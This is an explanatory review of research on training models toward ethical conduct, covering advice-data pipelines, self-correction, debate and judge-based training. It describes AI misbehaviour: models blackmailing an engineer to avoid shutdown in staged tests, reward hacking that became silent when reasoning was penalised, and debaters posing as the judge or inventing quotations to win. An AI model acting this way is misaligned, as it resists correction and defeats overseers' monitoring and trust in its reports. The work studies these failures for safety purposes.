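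The best training set consisted of conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and Claude advised the user what to do. These conversations did not resemble the tests. The question about the friend's false expense claims is similar to them, though the user there has less to gain from the wrong choice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved Claude's conduct as much as training on the 85 million tokens of staged misconduct scenarios. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training a model to advise people on their choices can therefore change its own conduct, at least in these tests.

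### Six steps to an answer

Claude wrote the advice data in a pipeline with six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have, into sections.
2. For each section, invent situations in which a user needs help with a hard problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Draft the prompt, including the user's message.
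4. Review the prompt and make it more realistic, for example by removing a greeting in which the user gives their name.
5. Write a first answer under an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have a new instance of Claude read the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

Kutasov and colleagues published one of the resulting conversations, chosen at random. The user manages cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any defensive measure that affects more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks whether to raise the limit for automated responses to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number and asks why an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, and whether the real bottleneck is the limit or the way staff approve requests. Questioning the user's framing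 like this is the opposite of framing acceptance, the fault that became slightly more common after the tournament of arguments. A single transcript can't show how often Claude does this in the others.

The researchers also trained models on data from incomplete versions of the pipeline, a method called ablation. Skipping the prompt review in step 4 raised misconduct to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Skipping the answer rewrite in step 6 raised it to 19%, close to the original model's 22%. Kutasov and colleagues credit the final step with a 19-fold reduction.

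This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that critiques made little difference to large models. They compared rewriting after a critique with rewriting without one, while the new ablation removed the rewriting altogether. Both results would make sense if a second attempt at an answer matters more than a separate list of the first attempt's faults.

### What could explain the drop

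The main strength of these results is that they measure behaviour. It is much easier to establish whether a model threatened Kyle than whether it argued well, and a model can't do better on this test just by writing in a style that a judge likes. The advice in the training examples also differed too much from the tests for the model to have passed them by copying.

It is less clear that self-critique improved the model's moral judgment. The reviewer in step 6 had a written standard, while the judge in the tournament had only a list of the qualities of a good argument, which didn't cover how anyone should behave. Bringing an answer closer to a written standard is easier than working out what is right without one, so Anthropic's success does not contradict the tournament's weak results.

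The ablation also changed more than the moral reasoning. A rewritten answer may be clearer, better informed or more thorough, and any of these could make it better training material. In one useful control, the reviewer would improve the answer without seeing the constitution. Another would keep the final advice but remove the reasons for it.

The earlier drop from 15% to 3% raises a similar problem. The extra instruction called for honesty and deference to human decisions, which are close to what the tests measure. The model may have learned from the transcripts to defer to people as much as to reason.

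Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that the advice "teaches ethical reasoning, not just correct answers". They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the assistant gives the user, since they had switched off its private thinking for these datasets. The results therefore don't show that the reasons the assistant learned to state determine its choices.

Some of the researchers' other experiments suggest a different explanation. They trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although it contained no exercises in advising users. Some of the stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, but the researchers accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. Training on advice could have worked in the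 same way, by giving the model a detailed picture of the character it is supposed to have.

The two explanations predict different results on harder questions. If the model learned to reason better about ethics, it should become less likely to side with whichever party tells the story in two-sided conflicts like ELEPHANT's. If it mainly took on a character, it might improve only where a decent person would obviously know what to do. The staged tests can't show which explanation is right, because blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody are all plainly wrong. Before training, a model might call blackmailing Kyle an "ethical gray area" and then do it. After the advice training, it considered five options and accepted that the company had the right to shut it down. It had become better at acting on a moral judgment that it could probably have stated before training.

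A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. Anthropic ran most of these experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It had pretrained both before publishing the original blackmail scenario, so neither could have read about it, but they could still have noticed that a situation looked staged. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

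### What the constitution asks for

The final rewrite follows the constitution, so its effect depends on the ethical guidance in that document. In *Claude's Constitution*, the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They accept that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but argue that rules can fail in unforeseen situations and can teach the wrong lesson. For example, if Claude learned to always recommend professional help to people with emotional problems, even when this was not in their interest, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

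Askell and colleagues explain the rules they do include, because they want Claude to understand and ideally agree with the reasons. They use "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, combined with the practical wisdom to apply them in real situations, rather than a fixed set of correct values.

The constitution is therefore a looser standard than an answer key. A reviewer rewriting advice on the fraud question could use the constitution's guidance on honesty and care for other people, but would still have to decide how to weigh a promise of secrecy against the harm to honest colleagues. On such questions, a model that reviews its own answers relies on its own judgment almost as much as the judge in the tournament did.

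In the document, Askell and colleagues are much firmer about human oversight of AI. They ask Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to stop or correct it, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. They also set a few absolute limits, which are meant to hold even if someone convinces Claude that ethics requires crossing them. Their reason is that training is imperfect. A model could have harmful values or mistaken views without anyone noticing, and its arguments might then seem sound to it.

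These limits are a direct safeguard against persuasive but mistaken moral arguments. The drawback is that Claude is also supposed to respect them when the argument is correct. Askell and colleagues think a good person in Claude's position would accept this drawback while people have no better way to detect a model's errors.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described an accident in which training put pressure on a model's stated reasoning. A penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, had also applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. The account appears in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presented the company's safety work on a new model.

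Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

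If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 1,000 at the start, 112 of them silent, would become 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning could have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, so the misplaced penalty probably caused the silence.

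OpenAI researchers warned in a 2025 paper that optimising a model's written reasoning directly can make it hide its intent without ending the misbehaviour. They also advised against putting strong pressure of this kind on advanced models, as Mowshowitz reports in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar effect in open models trained with the ordinary penalty for drifting from the starting point. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

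A reward for stated moral reasons could have the same effect, because a model can often raise its score by changing its words without changing its decision. If the model that processes expense claims were rewarded for moral explanations as well as for speed, it might learn to write about fairness to honest colleagues and still approve the friend's false receipts. The size of the effect could differ from that in Google's accident, since Google's penalty discouraged the model from admitting something, while a moral reward would encourage it to profess something.

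Masking private reasoning reduced this risk in the tournament of arguments, but no test there checked whether the visible argument reflected how the model had reached its verdict. In the advice experiments, Anthropic taught the model reasons by imitation and then measured its conduct in separate tests. A developer who rewards moral reasons directly would need such tests even more.

Such a test is harder to design for advice than for computer code. Google could detect silent shortcuts because they left signs in the solutions. But if a model advises a user to keep quiet about the fraud because the user seems to want that, and justifies the advice by appealing to loyalty, the answer may look principled. The real reason might show only when someone who seems to want the opposite advice asks the same question.

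## Experiments without training: models that criticise themselves or debate dilemmas

Before training a model on its own critiques and debates, researchers can examine what they contain by prompting a model with fixed weights to criticise its answers or argue with another model. If the critiques mostly describe faults that don't exist, training the model to imitate the resulting rewrites will teach it to make needless changes. Training with a reward can do somewhat better, but it can only select among arguments the model produces. Experiments without training take little compute, so researchers can compare many formats and add a control in which the same model thinks again on its own.

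### Correction on request

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested whether a model would avoid prejudiced answers just because somebody asked it to. They used models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. One test was BBQ, a large set of questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model has to say which of them was not comfortable using the phone. Nothing in the story indicates which, so the right answer is that it can't be determined.

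The researchers asked each question by itself, then with a request to avoid stereotypes, and then with both the request and a prompt to reason first about how to follow it. Without the request, larger models were more biased. Models with at least 22 billion parameters could correct for this when asked, and at 175 billion the request and the reasoning together reduced the bias score by 84%. The researchers had not defined bias for the models, so the models must have learned the concept well enough to act on a one-sentence request.

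Two other tests suggest that the models were following instructions more than judging what fairness required. In sentences about people's jobs, large models could choose pronouns that either had no correlation with the real share of women in each job or matched it almost perfectly, depending on the request. In a test about admission to a law school course, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. With the request and the reasoning, it became 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. Despite the name "self-correction", the models had no draft to correct in these tests, because the request came before the answer.

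### Correcting an answer without seeing the fault

A group around Guangliang Liu and Kristen Johnson at Michigan State University has studied models that revise their answers over several rounds. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on BBQ, the pronoun test and RealToxicity, in which a model must continue a text without toxic language. Its answers improved on all three. The researchers also measured how closely its hidden states, the numbers a network computes between input and output, resembled a pattern associated with toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 2, the best result was about 0.98 and the worst 1.03. They proposed that the correction is superficial: the request moves acceptable words up the model's ranking but leaves its harmful associations mostly intact. The measure is indirect, though, and a small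 internal shift may be enough to change an answer.

The group's behavioural evidence is stronger. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small models that had corrected an answer could recognise what was wrong with it. Mistral-7B became worse at naming the stereotyped group for four of six kinds of bias. It also had trouble telling which of two of its own texts was less toxic, though it had often succeeded in making them less toxic. On all 12 measures, feedback from a separate, stronger model improved its answers more than a bare request to correct them. The request reduced its average toxicity score from 0.053 to 0.043, and the feedback reduced it to 0.022.

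In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, July 2025), the group looked for the shortcut that might explain this. They first tested whether models that corrected themselves successfully could also say whether the text stereotyped a particular group. The models were right in at most 67% of these cases, when guessing would be right in half. They then fine-tuned small models on short texts made of several parts, including a situation, a statement that it involved a stereotype, and an action such as treating men and women equally. Without the action, the models became much worse at correcting themselves. Without the statement, they usually became better, and a fuller explanation of the stereotype made nearly all of them worse than before fine-tuning. The models had apparently learned to pick the right option from the wording without using the reason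 that connects the two.

BBQ makes such a shortcut easy. The right answer to every ambiguous question the group used is that it can't be answered, so a model can score perfectly by choosing that option whenever somebody mentions stereotypes. The question about the friend's false expense claims has no option that is always safe.

The group was more optimistic in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, October 2025). They repeated the requests to zephyr-7b, a model built on Mistral-7B, and its performance settled in the first round on multiple-choice questions about bias and after about six rounds on toxic language. The model also became more certain of its answers, although repetition gave it no new information about what was right. The process could settle in either direction. When the researchers inserted an immoral instruction, the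 hidden states moved towards toxicity at once, even after several rounds of moral instructions.

These studies used small models, and nearly all of their moral tests concern bias or toxic language, where people largely agree on which answer is better. They are therefore weak evidence about how a current large model would criticise its own advice on a dilemma. But other work supports the general worry. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes moral self-correction as often brittle and dependent on shallow heuristics, and reports better results from training models to diagnose the error first. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, finds that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and notes that a model's own feedback can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The reviewer in Anthropic's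 training pipeline did have a written constitution to work from.

### Repairing a definition

Philosophers have long tested moral ideas by looking for counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus proposes that justice means paying back what one owes, and Socrates asks about a man who lends someone a weapon, goes mad and wants it back. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, including lying, cheating, forgiving and consenting, and had language models revise them repeatedly. In each round, one copy of a model invented a case that the definition got wrong, and another copy repaired the definition. This is close to how Rawls thought people should adjust their principles, and it tests self-critique on harder material than stereotypes.

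In some runs, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for ten rounds. In others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Opus 4.5 also scored the results. In the mixed runs, definitions became modestly more accurate in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. But they kept growing, from 11 words to 95 on average, and many turned into lists of special cases. Their conciseness score fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5.

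The models also kept returning to earlier definitions. In the runs with Opus 4.5 alone, the model added and dropped, about four times per run, the condition that an expert must understand principles and not only know facts. Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs did not noticeably help.

Poor criticism is a likely cause. Opus 4.5 accepted 69% of its own first counterexamples as valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from the second half of a run. In the mixed runs, the share fell from 48% to 9%. Some decline is natural, because a better definition is harder to fault. But the critic had to produce a counterexample every time, even if the definition was already good, and the other copy then had to repair it. So by the end of the mixed runs, most repairs addressed faults that did not exist.

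Even these figures are probably too generous. Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus runs and accepted 32% on average. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same ones. One counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Opus 4.5 accepted it and appealed to developmental psychologists, while four of the five people replied that such play is not a game. People disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with the model, so their ratings can't be treated as the correct answers. But in 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and Opus 4.5, the model had accepted what the person rejected. A judge with this leaning would reward critics for inventing objections.

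Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game, so nobody knows whether a group of philosophers would do better over ten rounds. The developers have since replaced all four models. The lesson for developers who want to train on such material is to keep only the first round or two and allow the critic to find nothing wrong.

### A thousand disputes from Reddit

In a debate, the criticism comes from another model, which may raise different points. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested debate on 1,000 everyday conflicts that people had posted on Reddit in early 2025. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to choose one of five verdicts on who was at fault, including that nobody was. They debated without a judge until they agreed or had completed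 four rounds.

In the simultaneous format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, then read each other's explanations and answered again. They agreed immediately in 53% to 66% of cases, depending on the pair, and never agreed in 9% to 17%. In the turn-taking format, the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of both formats. It estimates how much more likely a language model was to choose a verdict if it had chosen the same one in the previous round, or if another model had just chosen it in the current round. The last two columns of the table give these effects as multipliers of the odds, so 1 means no effect.

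| Model | Changed its first verdict in simultaneous debates | Effect of its own last verdict | Effect of another model's verdict in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6–3.1% | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28–34% | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33–41% | 2.76 | 5.21 |

In the simultaneous format, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of the 1,000 disputes it debated with Gemini. But when it had not yet given a verdict, it readily adopted the first speaker's. If Claude opened a turn-taking debate with GPT-4.1, the two agreed within one round almost 90% of the time, compared with about 40% if GPT-4.1 opened. The disputes were the same, so the difference came from the order of speaking. A model trained on the agreed verdicts would therefore learn partly from the effects of that order.

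The instructions themselves affected the verdicts. When Gemini judged the disputes alone, it cleared the person who wrote the post about 27% of the time. When its instructions described a debate, it did so about 51% of the time in the first round, before it had seen another model's answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less. When the researchers told the models to prioritise convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts less often, and Claude and GPT-4.1 failed to agree on 18% of disputes, up from 9%. Training debaters with a reward for winning puts the same kind of pressure on them.

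Some evidence suggests that the models did more than copy each other's verdicts. When two models started out disagreeing and ended up agreeing, the overlap between the values in their explanations, such as honesty or personal autonomy, grew by 30% to 60%. When they failed to agree, it grew by at most 17%. Real persuasion could explain this, but so could one model copying the other's reasons along with its verdict.

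Sachdeva and van Nuenen acknowledge that the three models they tested are outdated, because newer ones reason before answering. They ran each experiment once. They also tried DeepSeek-V3.2 and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. DeepSeek changed its position as rarely as GPT-4.1 but did not follow the first speaker. The size and even the direction of these effects therefore differ between models.

### Debaters with a character

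A separate team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, gave the debaters different personas in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025). The 500 personas differed in age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B played them, though newer models have since surpassed all four. The debates covered 131 relationship conflicts on which human annotators were evenly divided, and pairs of personas that disagreed about who was to blame debated for up to five rounds.

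Politics and personality had the strongest effects on both the first verdict and the debate. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, and so did open and agreeable personas, partly because they were easier to persuade. A single model can therefore produce quite different debates depending on a few lines of description. This could be useful to a developer who wants varied arguments, but the choice of personas also partly determines which conclusion the debate reaches.

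The models became more confident during the debates, whether or not they changed their verdict. Another model, which scored their arguments, rated their appeals to logic, emotion and credibility as weaker as the debates went on. A rise in a model's confidence is therefore poor evidence that it was given a good argument.

Unlike in the Reddit study, the order of speaking made no significant difference to confidence or agreement. This may be because both debaters had given a verdict before the debate began, whereas the second speaker in the turn-taking format had not. GPT-4.1 also kept to its verdict once it had given one. If this explanation is right, collecting every debater's verdict in private first would be a simple way to reduce order effects.

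### Arguing for and against one's own view

In debate training, a model often has to defend a position it would not choose itself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, examined whether this affects how well it argues. They collected 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas from MoralChoice, and asked four models each question several times in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave stable answers. The models tended to have clear priorities. For instance, they always put obeying the law above keeping a promise. On the fraud question, a similar leaning might favour reporting the friend.

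o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated each other, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. The models won more often when they defended their own view, both in debate and in consultancy, where they had no opponent. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. All five models have newer successors.

Another explanation is that the judge already agreed with them. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged 24 debates on each question in the simultaneous format and on average chose the same side in 84.5% of them, whichever models were arguing. Its own opinion evidently decided many debates. Models trained on similar text are likely to share many opinions, so a debater defending its own view would often be defending the judge's view too. Some questions were also clear-cut, with one side easier to defend. Carro and colleagues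 did not measure the judge's opinions in advance, but they suggest doing so in future work.

When the researchers described a judge who would disagree with a debater's view, the debater often chose to argue for the judge's side instead. It rarely abandoned its own view without such a description. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage in nearly every pairing.

The most surprising result came when GPT-5-chat compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, without being told which one matched that model's view. It tended to prefer the argument against the model's view, particularly for clarity and relevance. These arguments also offered more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one doesn't believe takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt that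 the comparison applies to models.

A reward for winning and a reward for argument quality can favour different arguments. Debate training rewards winning, while the tournament of arguments on dilemmas from novels used something closer to a reward for quality. No human judged the debates or the arguments in this study, so it is unclear which reward is closer to what a thoughtful person would choose.

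### Better judgment or conformity?

Agreement among models after a discussion is good evidence for their verdict only if each model had its own reasons to accept it. A change of answer doesn't show that a model has seen a good reason, because models also change their answers without seeing anyone else's. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, on difficult exam questions. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

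When the copies reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers. Copies that kept an answer when alone still switched to another copy's answer 29% of the time after seeing the answers without reasons. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error and 295 introduced one, while the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. A majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions both after the full exchange of reasoning and after each copy had reconsidered alone, but the exchange used 57% more text.

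In a further test, the researchers chose the answers that a copy saw from the four others. The copy's accuracy rose sharply with the number of correct answers shown. It was 5.6% when none of the four was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used 2,400 questions, a third about values and moral judgment and the rest about knowledge and safety. Three copies of a model either debated each question or reconsidered it alone for the same number of rounds. The researchers tested two recent small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the older Llama-3.1-8B.

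To find out when a model changed its mind, they made it answer after it had read the other copies' messages but before it could write any reasoning. In debates where Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer, this early answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it changed its answer alone. Gemma-4-E4B showed a similar gap and Llama-3.1-8B a smaller one. Much of the reasoning that a copy writes in a debate may therefore justify a decision it has already made, as Haidt argues human reasoning often does. A model trained on these transcripts could learn to write such justifications.

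The copies were still influenced by each other's reasons. When the researchers removed either the answers or the reasoning from the messages, the reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the messages' influence on questions about values. But the same text had considerably more influence when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier opinion.

Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent opinions the three copies were worth:

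$$n = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between one copy being right and another being right. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated, in which case the three copies count as three voters, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together, in which case they count as one. On questions where the copies disagreed at first, they counted as between 1.02 and 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate. Copies that reconsidered alone counted as between 1.70 and 2.10.

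In a shorter, three-round version, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two of the models, with no clear gain for the third. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after each had reconsidered alone. These figures cover only questions with a recorded answer, so they leave out the real dilemmas.

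Discussion can also shift a group's opinions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same model discuss classic dilemmas and rate how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to save several, such as by pushing someone to their death, discussion raised the odds of a more approving rating by about 80%. All six models showed this effect (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, two versions of Qwen and GPT-4.1), though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Discussion did not significantly change ratings in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as by flipping a switch.

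Following the majority can't easily explain this, since it would make the copies more alike but not necessarily more approving. Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. In the models, Keshmirian and colleagues found either less sensitivity to moral rules or a greater tendency to treat strangers and friends alike. A utilitarian might see the shift as progress, while a Kantian might see it as a failure. If a developer trained a model on the outcome of such discussions, the model could adopt the shift without anyone deciding that it should.

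Suppose three copies of a model discuss the fraud question, and two of them initially answer that the user should report the friend. When Batra and colleagues' debates began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, the final answer matched the original majority's in 73% to 83% of cases. A developer who kept only the discussions that ended in agreement would mostly collect the majority's initial answers, along with the third copy's reasons for changing its answer. To test whether the discussion contributed anything, the developer could have each copy reconsider alone for the same number of rounds and compare the verdicts.

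## Debate training on questions with known answers

Most experiments on debate before a judge use reading, mathematics or programming tasks, where an answer key shows whether the right side won. In some experiments, models that became more persuasive also made their judges more accurate, while in others they learned to fool the judge. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers set up the debates.

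### Stories the judge cannot read

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a tempting wrong one. The judge saw only their speeches, which totaled at most 900 words. A program marked the quotations that appeared in the story.

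Model judges chose the right answer 48% of the time without help and 76% of the time after a debate. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. With consultancy, in which a single model defended the wrong answer half the time, model judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%.

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without training their weights. They had the debater write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. Verdicts became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the selection helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Khan and colleagues warn that their result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't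 tell.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, logic and science. Debate produced better verdicts than consultancy throughout, but it clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, a weaker judge gained little or nothing from debate, and a judge as capable as the debaters often did worse with it. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker than Khan and colleagues had found. Part of the early success therefore came from debaters passing on information, which is easier than exposing bad reasoning.

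Neither study trained a model to debate, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, again using stories that the judge couldn't read, and fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge. Training the model to win debates made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although the reward never depended on the right answer. Training it as a consultant made it more convincing but left the judge no more accurate.

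The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories as they had before training. For the trained consultants, 98% of the material quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge not used in their training. Their success rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the consultants was 0.51, apparently because they had learned some quirks of the training judge.

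Rebuttal added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 75% of the time after reading speeches by two consultants, one for each answer and neither aware of the other, and 77% of the time after a debate. It was also as accurate after one round of debate, when neither side could reply to the other, as after two. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from comparing the evidence for both answers here, whereas the theory of debate relies on each side refuting the other's errors.

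### A critic for mathematics problems

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published an experiment in which Alice solves a problem and Bob criticizes her solution. The judge sees the whole problem, so Bob can't help by quoting hidden text and can help only by finding an error in Alice's solution.

A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was the policy and played both parts, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model judged a stronger one. The same would be true if a developer used last year's model to judge its next one.

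Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training in which Alice faced the judge without an opponent. They also trained a third policy with rewards taken directly from the answer key, to estimate the best any judge could do.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding Bob produced a modest gain, closing 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge and the answer key, or about 45% of the gap. The more important difference appeared after Alice's accuracy peaked. Without Bob, her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, but with him, her accuracy stayed close to its best level for the rest of the training. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop there, which makes a method that keeps accuracy steady more valuable than one with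 a slightly higher peak.

The researchers measured the judge's reliability by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict matches the key and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to it:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. If 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.63. If the policy then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Its approval rate would rise from 75% to 96%, but the coefficient would fall to 0.20. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily when Alice had no critic and remained stable for much longer when she had one.

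Debate took more training steps to reach its peak. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable.

### What the players learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to pose as the judge or as Bob in comments within her solutions. She did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and later in almost all. She also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and its checks became superficial, even though its weights never changed.

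With Bob in the game, Alice stopped posing as other people but still took shortcuts. Bob often conceded at first but rarely by the end. Many of his objections were sound, for instance that Alice had skipped a step. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these seldom won him a majority of the judge's votes.

Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end because he got more reward for attacking them, so a developer can't keep a critic honest through instructions alone. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she started with much lower accuracy, but she learned from the reward to ignore the instruction and reached a similar peak.

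In another variant, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming she had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a reply before the verdict restored her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge, although she used part of it to match Bob's emphasis. A reply had made no difference with the stronger judge.

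The researchers also used the answer key to find out what was limiting Bob's performance. He learned to judge solutions accurately when they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was right, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Learning to recognise the truth was evidently much easier for him than getting this judge to accept it.

Some simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than showing it one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This suggests that the tournament of moral arguments may also be prone to reward hacking, since all its rewards came from such comparisons. Using a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic.

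### When the critic takes over

Kenton and colleagues got their good results only with the word limit on Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Even at the highest limit, 150 words, he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think that unless something restrains the players, debate training with current models will usually end with them hacking the judge.

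They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained one model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems. The proposals became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every proposal in harsh, emphatic language, whether or not it contained an error. The judge then rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree with the proposal at first, then condemn it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

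The proposals improved even though the verdicts got worse, probably because training compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose a hostile critic gets the judge to reject 70% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.05, so training still favours right answers. A judge can therefore help to improve answers overall even when its verdicts are no use for deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Training stops favouring right answers once the critic is so persuasive that the judge rejects right and wrong answers equally often.

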